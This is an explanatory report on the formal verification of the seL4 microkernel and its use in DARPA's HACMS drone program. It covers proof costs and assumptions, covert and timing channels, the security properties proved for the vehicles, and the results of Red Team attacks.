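The processor runs machine instructions, and a compiler could translate verified C code wrongly. The team first tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, which has its own proof of correctness, but the verified kernel crashed. The cause was in the scripts that controlled linking, which joins the compiled pieces into one program. They relied on behavior of the usual compiler, GCC, that the C standard does not guarantee. The problem was easy to fix, but it showed that the theorem about the C code had depended on these scripts too. CompCert's guarantee also assumes that a program obeys the C standard, and a kernel has to break the standard in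 places, for instance by treating numbers as memory addresses.

The researchers therefore compared the compiled program with the C code directly. One tool derives a mathematical description of each function's behaviour from its machine instructions. Another puts this description and that of the C function into a common form, and automatic provers then try to show that the machine code refines the C code. When GCC used mild optimization, this succeeded for every function in the original proof except the low-level hardware functions that the proof already assumed to be correct. At the usual, stronger level, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. The check found no real compiler errors. Because it uses several provers instead of one, Klein and colleagues do not count the chain down to the machine code as a single theorem.

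### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues counted the effort as follows, revising some of the team's earlier estimates downward.

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Functional correctness | 20.5 person-years, including 9 on general tools |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 person-months |
| Noninterference | 40.7 person-months |
| Check of the compiled program | about 2 person-years |

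The integrity proof is 10,500 lines long and the noninterference proof 27,756. By 2014 the proofs and specifications totalled 480,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000. Developing the kernel and proving its functional correctness cost 362 dollars per line of code. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of 1,000 dollars per line for a less demanding certification.

Integrity took a small fraction of the effort that functional correctness did, but only because functional correctness had already been proved. The team estimated that proving noninterference directly about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years. Almost half of the 40.7 months went into removing choices that the abstract specification had left open and repairing the older proofs to match. So proving these properties required a complete account of what the kernel does, even though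 stating them does not. Everyone who builds on the kernel can use the same theorem, which saves effort later.

Changes to the kernel can also take a lot of work to verify. Adding a new kind of single-use capability for replies changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke so many invariants that reverifying the kernel took about a person-year.

### What the proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project's current list, contains these assumptions:

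- Assembly code. Entering and leaving the kernel and controlling the hardware directly take about 340 lines of handwritten assembly on Arm processors, which the proofs assume to be correct.
- Hardware. The processor must behave as its model predicts, so nobody may tamper with it or run it outside its operating conditions.
- Caches and address translation. The kernel must manage both correctly, and this must not affect its behavior in any other way.
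- Boot code. About 1,200 lines run before the kernel reaches its starting state, and the current proofs leave them out.
- The kernel's own view of memory. The proofs fully cover the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory. But the same mechanism also affects the kernel's own accesses, and people worked out by hand which conditions make that safe. The proof checker cannot tell whether they missed one.
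- Devices with direct memory access. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's protection, and could overwrite the kernel. A system must either do without them or verify their drivers.
- Side channels. The confidentiality proof covers only the paths for information that appear in the model. The project states that the model does not capture all of them.

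The integrity and confidentiality theorems also assume that the machine starts in a state that fits the policy. The team wrote a start-up program that creates every object and capability from a description of them. By 2014 the team had proved the program's design correct, but not yet its C code.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness or integrity defect in verified code after the corresponding proof was finished. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project has an interest in reporting a good record, but outsiders found a similar pattern when they attacked a different verified program.

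### How an assumption failed in CompCert

Csmith, the program that exposed the CompCert bugs, generates only C programs with a single correct result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compiled each one with several compilers, so any difference in the results meant at least one compiler was wrong.

CompCert wrongly translated a program that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is either 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled program returned no. This was one of six similar bugs, all in the front end, the stage that reads and interprets the C code. The front end was outside the proof at the time. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of it.

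Two further bugs were in code that the proof covered. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field on the PowerPC processor. The proof's logic was sound, but its model of the processor omitted this limit. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted.

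Csmith found errors in the middle stage of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's, which the proof did cover. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors.

For seL4, this suggests that a tester should spend little time on the verified C code and much more on the assembly, the boot code and the hardware model, where attackers can also focus their effort.

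### Covert channels

Side channels, the last item on seL4's list, are part of a problem older than any of these proofs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, which the program might secretly pass to the program's owner. He called the task of preventing this the confinement problem, and pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong result, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

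Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others need no write permission. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while someone else is reading it, the program can open a file for reading to signal 1 and close it to signal 0. The owner reads the signal by trying to open the same file for writing, and two more files serve as clocks to keep the two sides in step. The program can also alternate between computing and heavy disk use, which the owner notices as changes in the machine's speed. This signal is noisy, but coding can get a message through as long as the program has some effect on the speed.

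Lampson sorted the leaks into three groups. Storage channels use any stored state that one program can alter and another can observe, such as a file lock. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service, in which a program could encode a few bits. Covert channels, in Lampson's narrow sense, are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the system. Today the term usually includes storage channels too.

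Lampson wrote that the main difficulty with storage channels was identifying all the kinds of storage a system provides. The seL4 proof made an advance on this problem. If the kernel reads a stored value and lets it affect what a partition observes, the proof fails until someone deals with the channel. Murray and colleagues found several channels this way, including ones in parts of the C code that the abstract specification had omitted. The proof can still miss storage that the kernel never accesses. For example, if someone ported seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still succeed.

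Legitimate channels are a matter for the policy, because noninterference does not restrict what passes along a permitted arrow.

### Timing and time protection

The proofs do not rule out timing channels, and Murray and colleagues listed some that certainly existed in their kernel. For example, seL4 disables interrupts while it handles a call, so a partition that makes a long call just before its slice ends delays the next partition. The kernel could refuse calls near the end of a slice, but this would reduce performance, so Murray and colleagues left the choice to whoever builds a particular system.

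Shared caches are harder to deal with. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) uses two programs to illustrate how a shared cache leaks information. One program reads some memory, which displaces the other's data from the cache. The second program's next access to that data is slow, and the delay reveals which part of memory the first program used, even though the kernel checked and permitted every access.

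Time protection is the proposed remedy for timing channels. The kernel should divide up everything in the processor that affects timing, just as it divides up memory. It can give each partition its own part of a shared cache, or reset the hardware to a fixed state whenever the partition changes. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, dates the first paper on the idea to 2018. That year the group also examined timing channels on several Intel and Arm processors and tested the processors' hardware defenses.

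Software cannot do this without processor support. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) introduced an instruction called fence.t that clears the vulnerable state inside a processor core and makes the time needed to switch partitions independent of what happened before. Its designers built it into a RISC-V processor and used it from an experimental version of seL4.

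A proof that seL4 prevents timing channels is still under way. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* gives a machine-checked theorem, but about a generic model of an operating system. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the real kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. The method has to track every memory address that the kernel touches, because touching an address changes the cache. In July 2026 Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, wrote that the effort relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. A theorem about timing would therefore add a demanding assumption about the processor to those the existing seL4 proofs make.

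### What was proved by 2026

seL4 is verified only for particular processors and settings. *Verification Status of Time Protection and Microkit-based OS Services* (Sison, October 2024) lists functional correctness proofs for Arm, RISC-V and 64-bit x86 processors, but the full set of security proofs only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by members of the original seL4 team, announced in August that it had also proved confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, which most phones and many embedded computers use. Functional correctness and integrity were already proved for 64-bit Arm, so the security proofs now cover it too, but work on verified start-up had only begun.

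In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality configuration on RISC-V. Mixed criticality means that vital code, such as a car's brake control, shares a processor with less important code and must still run on time. The configuration changes large parts of the kernel, so the older proofs did not apply to it. Proofcraft's announcement does not cover integrity or confidentiality, and the company is still moving the proof to 64-bit Arm under a later DARPA program called PROVERS.

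The confidentiality proof used to require a fixed schedule of time slices, built into the kernel for the whole life of the system. seL4 version 15.0.0, released in 2026, lets a running system load a different fixed schedule, and Proofcraft extended the proofs to cover this. A vehicle's computer could use long slices while Linux boots, then switch to short ones so that every partition responds quickly.

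Most new processors have several cores, but seL4's ordinary multicore version, in which one kernel serves all of them, remains unverified and is one of the configurations in which people have found defects. Proofcraft is working on an alternative that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which keeps each copy closer to the single-processor kernel that the proofs describe. In April 2026 it reported progress on extending the proofs to this design but had not finished.

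## Which properties HACMS proved and where each came from

The seL4 theorems cover only the kernel. To make a claim about a whole quadcopter, the air team had to list what an attacker must not be able to do to it, then show that these properties held for the flight code, the radio software and the connections between programs. Most of the list came from general computer security and very little of it from aviation.

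### The attacker HACMS planned for

Fisher and colleagues describe an attacker who has no physical access to the vehicle but knows everything about it, including its architecture, its source code and how the engineers designed it. HACMS assumed the hardware was correct. Attackers also exploit weak passwords, careless or malicious users and bad configuration, but Fisher and colleagues concentrate on coding errors because attackers can turn these into working break-ins. They cite an IBM report that lists about 8,000 vulnerabilities for 2012, more than 42% of which had a public exploit (a ready-made attack).

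Such errors have little to do with what the software is for. *Secure Automotive Software* (Pike, Sharp and colleagues, 2017) notes that the 2011 attacks on a car's Bluetooth and cellular connections all relied on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Programmers have known about this flaw since at least 1972, and it looks the same in a car, a printer or a web server. Pike and colleagues worked at Galois, which had built a language to prevent it, so they had an interest in stressing the point, but the attacks are documented.

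To develop its requirements, the air team started with two public catalogues that cover all kinds of software. Cofer and colleagues took known attacks from one and worked down from general principles, such as identifying users and storing data securely, to requirements for an aircraft. They used the other for a list of common weaknesses to eliminate, including overflows, poor authentication and poor partitioning.

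Anyone can transmit on a radio frequency, so an attacker can always jam the link or flood the receiver, and no proof can guarantee that an order will arrive. The team could still require the aircraft to reject unauthorized orders and, when nobody is attacking the link, to carry out authorized ones promptly. They could also specify how the aircraft should protect itself when it detects such an attack. Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defense against an attacker who takes over an authorized user's identity.

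### The inventory

In the one-page *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher, the program's first manager, names three system-wide properties that the researchers proved: memory safety, protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages, and a guarantee that the vehicle acts on the authenticated messages it receives. The table adds the properties that other members of the program described.

| Property | Vehicle | Does the statement mention flight? | Who wrote it | Basis |
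|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Quadcopter, and the rewritten parts of the helicopter | No | Galois, as a rule of its Ivory language | Ivory's type system and code generated by Tower |
| The vehicle drops unauthenticated or malformed messages | Quadcopter | No | Air team, starting from public lists of attacks | System-wide proof |
| The motor controller receives messages only from the ground station | Quadcopter | It names the motor controller | Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota | Resolute argument over an AADL model |
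| The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the vehicle | Quadcopter | It names the motor controller | Air team | System-wide proof |
| Cryptographic keys do not leak | Quadcopter | No | Air team | Kernel separation, plus trust in the cryptography component |
| The camera's partition affects the rest only through permitted channels | Both | The theorem does not, but the policy names the vehicle's parts | Trustworthy Systems wrote the theorem, and the engineers of each vehicle wrote its policy | seL4 proofs |
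| A ground station controls only what its permission level covers | Helicopter | It names waypoints and the camera | A military standard, which the air team turned into contracts | AGREE proof over an AADL model |
| The vehicle stays inside a set area (geofence) | Both | Yes | HACMS researchers | Functional proof on the helicopter, with seL4 preventing tampering |
| The software determines when the vehicle is on the ground | Helicopter | Yes | HACMS researchers | Functional proof, with seL4 preventing tampering |

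Fisher and colleagues call the proofs about messages system-wide but do not name the tool used for each one. They also do not say whether an aircraft engineer or a proof specialist specified what the geofence and the ground detector had to do.

Only the last two properties refer to the aircraft's location. The claims about the motor controller would be the same for the motor of an insulin pump.

Without the guarantee that the motor controller acts on valid messages, a quadcopter could meet the specification by ignoring every message, since it would leak nothing, obey no intruder and keep its memory intact. The guarantee covers only messages that reach the vehicle, because radio signals can be jammed.

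The list of properties also grew as the assumed attacker gained more access to the vehicle. In the first phase, the attacker was at the far end of a radio link, and memory safety and the rules about messages covered the quadcopter's software. The second phase added Linux, so memory safety no longer held everywhere and separation had to contain whatever went wrong. In the third phase, the program considered a dishonest mechanic and a camera that arrives with malware installed, and it added the geofence, the first property about flight. The geofence also guards against undiscovered bugs, so attackers were only part of the reason for it.

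### Ivory and Tower

Galois created Ivory, a small programming language embedded in Haskell, for HACMS. Its compiler produces C code, but Ivory leaves out the operations that make C dangerous. It has no pointer arithmetic or null pointers, every array has a fixed length, and programs cannot allocate heap memory. To convert a number to another type, a programmer must choose a type that can hold every value of the old one or supply a default for values that do not fit.

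Memory safety therefore comes with the language, and nobody has to prove it separately for each function. In exchange, Ivory cannot express every computation. Pike (2016), in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, recommends using such a restricted language as the first of five hints. Haskell makes up for some of what Ivory lacks. For example, the quadcopter estimates its state with Kalman filters, which combine noisy sensor readings. The team described the filters as matrix algebra, and Ivory turned that description into C code nearly identical to what a careful programmer would have written by hand.

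*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that Ivory by itself gives assurance of robustness and freedom from crashes, but no high assurance of functional correctness. Ivory therefore does not guarantee that the filters estimate well. "Crashes" here means software crashes, and a memory-safe autopilot can still fly the vehicle into the ground.

The team rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight control functions in Ivory, along with critical control and communication functions on the helicopter. Cofer and colleagues knew of Rust, which has similar guarantees, but wanted the convenience of Haskell. Rust has since become a candidate for the same job, and *Veloxity* (2026) proposes drone firmware written in it.

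Tower extends Ivory to programs made of many tasks that run at once. The developer describes the tasks and the connections between them, and the Tower compiler generates both the C code that links the tasks and a model of the whole design for other tools to analyze. Because the code and the model come from one description, they cannot become inconsistent with each other. Programmers usually write such linking code, or glue code, by hand. It is conceptually simple, but whoever writes it has to understand the assumptions of every component it touches, and Pike and colleagues trace several published attacks on cars to mistakes in it.

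### Proving things about a diagram

The models are in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, an industry standard for describing embedded systems. An AADL model lists the processors, memories, networks, programs and tasks, and records which ones are connected. It treats each component as a black box. In 2014 the model of the quadcopter's flight software had over 7,000 lines and 35 tasks, and covered more than 50,000 lines of C.

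Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, describe a tool that builds an argument about such a model from rules that its users write. Their main example is the claim that the motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. One half of the argument is that only the ground station can produce messages that pass decryption. The other half is about connections, and its rule refers to itself:

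component x receives only decrypted messages if every connection into x either carries sensor data, or delivers its data unaltered from a source that is the decryption component or that itself receives only decrypted messages

Resolute applies the rule backwards from the motor controller. The motor controller gets its commands from the stability and navigation task, which gets them from the command handler, which gets them from the decryption component, where the search ends. The radio, the cryptography component and the cable driver in the noninterference example have the same arrangement, but Resolute finds it in a design rather than a kernel.

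Gacek and colleagues then added a safety controller to the design that could bypass decryption and send messages straight to the aircraft. With the same claims and rules, the argument failed, and Resolute showed which step failed. The controller is presumably there to make flying safer, but under the general property it counts as an unauthenticated path like any other. Somebody who understands the aircraft has to decide whether to remove the controller, authenticate it, or weaken the claim.

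The real model had seven times as many software components as the simplified one in the example, but very few rules needed changing. The largest change dealt with loops in the data flow, which the simple rule cannot handle. The new rules computed every component that a message could reach before decryption, then checked that none of these had access to the motor controller.

Under another rule, a process counts as protected from other processes if its operating system is seL4, or if every process that shares its physical memory is memory safe. Memory safety and the kernel's proven isolation can therefore substitute for each other. On the quadcopter's mission computer, seL4 kept the partitions apart. The flight computer ran eChronos, a small verified operating system that Trustworthy Systems designed for microcontrollers without memory protection, where the safety of the programs matters much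 more.

Resolute lets users write any rule and does not check whether it makes sense. Gacek and colleagues leave it to expert reviewers to judge the result.

AGREE, the air team's other tool for AADL models, deals with behavior over time. Each component has a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. AGREE tries to prove the contract of the whole from the contracts of its parts, and produces a counterexample scenario when it fails. Engineers have to check that the smallest parts meet their contracts by other means, such as testing. On the helicopter, the team used AGREE for STANAG 4586, a protocol that lets several ground stations share control of an aircraft. A station may need one level of permission to set a new waypoint and another to move the camera, and the helicopter must not act on a message from a station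 whose level is too low. The standard had already defined the levels, so the team did not have to decide who should have control.

### From the diagram to the running system

All of this depends on the running system matching the diagram. Configuring seL4 by hand invites mistakes. *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) reports that even a trivial program with two communicating parts needs more than 50 capabilities. The air team instead used a tool named Trusted Build to generate the operating-system settings, the schedule and the communication code from the AADL model. The team did not prove most of Trusted Build correct, but it did verify the code the tool used for messages between seL4 programs.

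CAmkES, the seL4 group's platform for building systems out of components, went further and generated proofs along with the code. One of these proofs shows that when all the kernel's objects and capabilities are grouped by component, the arrows between the groups match those in the engineer's design. The integrity and confidentiality theorems then apply to that design. By 2018 the group had demonstrated the whole process for one type of connection, a remote procedure call, in which one component calls a function in another.

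The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without proofs like seL4's, because its hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

### The geofence and the ground detector

It is hard to prove that a complicated controller always behaves correctly, so a monitor like the geofence checks the behavior while the system runs. Pike and colleagues recommend such monitors for cars. The researchers could prove the helicopter's geofence and ground detector functionally correct because both were small, and isolation by seL4 kept other software from tampering with them. Both types of proof were necessary, since malware could switch off even a perfect geofence that wasn't isolated, and isolation alone would not limit where the helicopter goes.

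Someone had to define "inside the area" and "on the ground", and those definitions can be wrong in ways a proof will not reveal. A geofence also depends on the position estimate it receives. If that estimate is off by a kilometre, correct code will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

The geofence is also hard to reconcile with the team's assumption that an authorized user may give any order. Whoever sets the boundary is presumably authorized too, but the monitor overrides a pilot who legitimately orders the aircraft across it. Safety rules about the physical world raise the question of whose wishes take precedence, which the rules about memory and messages did not.

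### Why general properties were enough

Part of the answer is that HACMS defended against intruders who break in through software flaws, and the same few kinds of flaw account for many break-ins everywhere. Pike and colleagues conjecture that 20% of vulnerability classes account for 80% of exploits, but they support this only by analogy with Microsoft's finding that 20% of its bugs caused 80% of the errors and crashes in Windows and Office.

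Memory safety alone would not have been enough. The original quadcopter sent its commands unencrypted, so an attacker could take it over without exploiting any coding error. The team had to add authentication and ensure that nothing could bypass it. But authentication is as general a property as memory safety. *Requirements and architectures for secure vehicles* (2016) credits the vehicles' resilience to careful requirements and architecture together with the removal of known weaknesses, which seems right.

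Another part of the answer is that the vehicles already flew acceptably. The helicopter had made autonomous flights for years. The quadcopter started from ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot. Galois' *SMACCMPilot*, an early announcement of the replacement, reports that Ivory's interface to C let the new autopilot reuse ArduCopter's components. Nobody had to define good flying because people could compare the new software with the old by flying both. The Red Team had to assess both how hard each vehicle was to attack and whether it still did what it was supposed to do.

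The comparison showed that, at the end of the first phase, the rebuilt quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow GPS waypoints. The proofs could not have revealed this loss, because every security property in the table could hold despite it. Without an earlier aircraft to compare with, the program would have needed another standard for adequate flight, and the security proofs probably could not have supplied one.

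The third reason is the design of the vehicles. Engineers could cut nearly every connection between the camera and the flight controls without losing a function anyone wanted, and the cryptography component checks the commands that must get through. Klein and colleagues required four properties of the mission computer. Three were about what must not leak out or get through, and the fourth was that the camera software must not influence flight. If the cryptography component is correct and the key can't be guessed, the way the components are connected establishes all four.

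Finally, the proof took a lot of work but could be reused. The same kernel ran on the quadcopter, the helicopter, the Army robot and the truck, so one proof served all four vehicles. Fisher and colleagues argue that the software most worth verifying is whatever people can reuse to build systems they can trust even under attack. Their candidates include separation kernels, compilers, file systems, web browsers and cryptographic algorithms, but not flight controllers.

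That one proof still depended on the kernel's long functional specification. Fisher and colleagues suggest this specification is one reason seL4 took so much more effort to verify than CompCert. Engineers who used seL4 on a vehicle did not have to repeat the verification.

### What remained to do by hand

The engineers had to draw up a policy for each vehicle. Klein and colleagues give a simplified account of how this was done on the helicopter. The original mission software was one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a single virtual machine on seL4, which by itself made nothing safer. Then they split that virtual machine into one for communication with the ground, another for camera-based navigation, and a small component through which both used the network. Next, they rewrote the ground communication, the cryptography and the mission manager as separate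 programs running directly on seL4, and left the camera and the WiFi in Linux.

Each split was a judgment, because smaller partitions contain damage better but cost more to build and spend more time exchanging messages. The engineers also had to decide how much they could restrict each channel while still letting the aircraft work. After HACMS, DARPA funded a successor called CASE to automate some of this. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) lists automatic changes to an architecture in response to threats, and security components generated from specifications. The workflow in Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) generates security requirements in a separate step, before any change to the design.

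The helicopter also kept a channel out of the untrusted partition, because the mission manager uses data from the camera software. Isolation guarantees that a hijacked camera partition can do no worse than send false data, so the mission manager validates what it receives. Deciding what counts as valid requires knowledge of cameras and navigation, which the kernel theorem does not include.

At a 2017 briefing, Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). The program established less than that. In the abstract of the air team's final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (2017), Cofer, Backes and colleagues claimed provable security against "many classes of cyber-attack". Klein and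 colleagues, some of whom had also worked on that report, wrote a year later that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security analysis of the whole vehicle was still informal. They expected that a single theorem covering everything was feasible but would take more work.

They also said the method suits systems whose security property can be achieved through "purely architecture-level enforcement", possibly with a few small trusted components such as the one for cryptography. They expected it to yield less where the architecture changes while the system runs, or where the property depends on the behavior of trusted components that are too numerous or too large.

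## What the red-team attacks on the vehicles showed

No single theorem covered a whole vehicle, so the best evidence about a vehicle as a whole comes from the Red Team's attacks. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) is the team's final report. Most other accounts of the tests come from the program's managers or the researchers who rebuilt the vehicles, and are more flattering.

### The testers and their rules

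Draper led the Red Team, and Oxford University helped it develop tools for finding flaws mathematically. The security firm AIS did most of the attacking. Its testers started with the manuals and design documents, then used each vehicle as an ordinary operator would to see how it behaved. They built their own model of the system and guessed where flaws were likely because the designers might have run short of time or made compromises. Then they took the software and hardware apart, probed each component, and wrote a separate attack for each suspected weakness.

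Fisher and colleagues describe six-week rounds of testing. The testers had the source code and documentation, which saved them work that a real intruder would have to do first. After Phase 1, their task was to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly. The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that required touching the aircraft.

Cofer and colleagues call the testers "friendly adversaries" who reported what they found so that the builders could fix it in the next version. This improved the vehicles, but it weakens the last rounds as evidence, because by then the builders had had years to fix the kinds of flaw this team was good at finding. A new team with different habits might have found others.

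### The original vehicles

In the first round, the testers attacked the unmodified vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out.

The helicopter looked like a harder target, and DARPA recalls that Boeing's engineers were confident nobody could break into it. According to Cofer and colleagues, the testers broke in within an hour through configuration mistakes and memory errors involving components from other suppliers. From there they reached the flight computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

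The testers' success against the original vehicles is some evidence that their later failures were not due only to a lack of skill. But those vehicles were easy targets, so the early successes reveal little about how well the same people would do against a hard one.

### From a radio link to root access

The air team delivered its first rebuilt quadcopter after 16 months. The testers spent six weeks attacking it and failed to break in. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet." This version had no untrusted software on board, so the attacks could not test isolation.

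Phase 2 added Linux and the camera, and Fisher and colleagues describe two tests. In the first, the testers again tried to break in from outside and failed. In the second, the program gave them root access to the Linux partition. In six weeks, they found no way to escape the partition or disrupt the vehicle from inside it. During one flight, they launched a full attack from the quadcopter's Linux partition. It destroyed the unprotected vision application, but the flight functions continued as before.

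The test with root access is the more informative of the two. When an attack from outside fails, it is hard to tell whether Linux resisted it or the kernel would have contained it anyway. Testers with root access already controlled Linux, so only the kernel, its configuration and the permitted channels still restricted them. The result agrees with the integrity theorem, which assumes nothing about the code in a partition. It also bears on the settings that the team generated for seL4, which are outside the theorem and where a mistake could have left a way out. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, one purpose of the exercise was to find such missed assumptions and interface problems.

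The rebuilt helicopter went through the same round of attacks with the same result, and its flight tests took place 18 months earlier than planned. The safety pilot reported unchanged handling, which eased a reasonable worry that control software might respond late when it has to pass messages between partitions. But the pilot could judge only the conditions on those flights and could have missed a rare delay.

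### Malware aboard the helicopter

In Phase 3, the program let the attack start from inside the aircraft. In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around the nearby hills while malware from two sources attacked its mission computer. The safety pilot did not touch the controls.

In one attack, a compromised maintenance device infected the data-logging software with a virus through a USB port that normally holds a drive for recording flight data. The virus then tried to reach the camera-control software and tell the camera to stow itself. That would end the mission, because this helicopter can take guidance from its camera, which locks on to a point on the ground and calculates that point's position so that the helicopter can circle it. Cofer told Aviation Today that the virus succeeded against the original software. On the rebuilt helicopter,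 the data logger and the camera software each had their own partition and their own copy of Linux, and the virus never got past the data logger.

The second attack started in the camera software, simulating malicious code planted by a supplier. It tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into airspace that the team had declared off limits for the test, but it also failed. By then the helicopter had a geofence as well as isolation. Fisher and colleagues credit the new functions together with the earlier improvements, so we can't tell from this flight how much each contributed.

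The team ran a similar comparison with the quadcopter. In the version without partitions, the attackers got in over unprotected WiFi, reached the Linux system that ran the camera, and used a memory error to access the encryption keys. They overwrote the keys with their own, disrupted the video and replaced the ground station. Aviation Today reports that the authentication and encryption component was itself secure, but the attackers did not need to break it once they could change its keys. After the team put the camera in its own partition, attackers could still interrupt the video but could not reach the keys.

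These demonstrations used attacks the team had prepared in advance, so they are weaker evidence of security than six weeks of open-ended searching for vulnerabilities. They are better evidence of why an attack succeeded or failed, because the team tried the same attack on two versions of the same aircraft.

DARPA writes that two test pilots were aboard the helicopter during the attack, and presents this as a sign of how much it trusted the software. The risk was probably smaller than it sounds, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and fly by hand.

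### What the testers still found

Draper Laboratory reports that the testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components of the final vehicles. They did find other vulnerabilities, and some of the critical ones were in communications. The participants had decided early on to leave many aspects of communications security out of the program. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, the testers found a corresponding critical one in the new vehicles.

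This is hard to reconcile with Cofer and colleagues' statement that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. They quote the Red Team's favorable finding about memory, arithmetic and isolation, but the communications problems appear in the next paragraph of the Draper report. Draper does not list these flaws by vehicle, so they may have been mainly in the ground vehicles. Alternatively, Cofer and colleagues may not have counted flaws that the program had put out of scope. Neither explanation is fully satisfactory, since the air team had rewritten the quadcopter's code for communicating with the ground station.

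Slightly more detail is public about one communications flaw from an earlier stage. While preparing to analyze an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, Red Team members noticed that it was open to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The team then confirmed that its tools could find the same attack, first in a hand-built model and then in a model that a tool had extracted from the generated C code. The air team had proved that the quadcopter drops every malformed or unauthenticated message, but a replayed message can be well formed and carry valid authentication. A vehicle with that proved property may therefore still obey an order that its operator gave ten minutes ago and no longer wants.

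The testers also saw engineers misuse the verification tools. Non-experts could not always tell which uses of a tool the proofs covered, and Draper Laboratory warns that such users may believe they have stronger guarantees than they do.

Other problems came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. The testers got an aircraft to violate its geofence. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its design relied on a poor model of how well it could slow down.

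A vehicle can crash because its software assumes the wrong braking deceleration, even if the code is memory safe, isolated and correct with respect to its specification. A vehicle traveling at speed v and braking with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose the software assumes a deceleration of 4 meters per second squared, but the vehicle can reach only 2 on loose gravel. At 10 meters per second, the software allows 12.5 meters for stopping, but the vehicle needs 25.

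These are only two cases, and Draper gives few details of either. But both concern how a vehicle moves, where a mistake can injure someone. In both, the weak point was a description someone had to write of a particular vehicle or its surroundings. The testers found no such failure in the isolation between partitions, whose theorem is the same for every vehicle.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, "implies someone cannot hack it." That is true only as far as the specification covers everything an attacker might want to do. The replay attack and the braking model are examples of what a specification can miss.

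### The public challenge and what came after

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the program for the convention's aircraft and spacecraft section, describes the task. Participants connected over Wi-Fi to an isolated virtual machine on the mission computer, and had to break out of it and read or write the encryption keys that protected the vehicle's telemetry. The quadcopter's software was running, but the aircraft could not fly.

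DARPA's Ray Richards says in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* that no participant succeeded. Participants were allowed to crash the camera software or the whole virtual machine, and Cofer explained that the ground station could restart it.

The evidence from the challenge is weaker than Gernot Heiser (2021) suggested when he told the seL4 community that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively." The village's in-person workshops ran for six hours on each of two days, and Air Force Magazine doesn't say how many people tried. That is much less time than six weeks, although the software was open source and participants could have studied it beforehand. The challenge did add something to Phase 2, because reading the keys counted as a win and a leak through a covert channel would therefore have been enough. The accounts of Phase 2 concentrate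 on escaping from the partition and disrupting the vehicle.

DARPA writes that nobody has ever hacked the system. How much this means depends on how many capable people have tried, and the software's later use offers limited evidence of that. Fisher and colleagues describe the Phase 3 work on other military systems, such as satellites, as studies of varying depth. Each study produced a report on which HACMS technologies might help, and only some included a proof of concept. These proofs of concept covered part of the system and did not have to withstand years of attacks.

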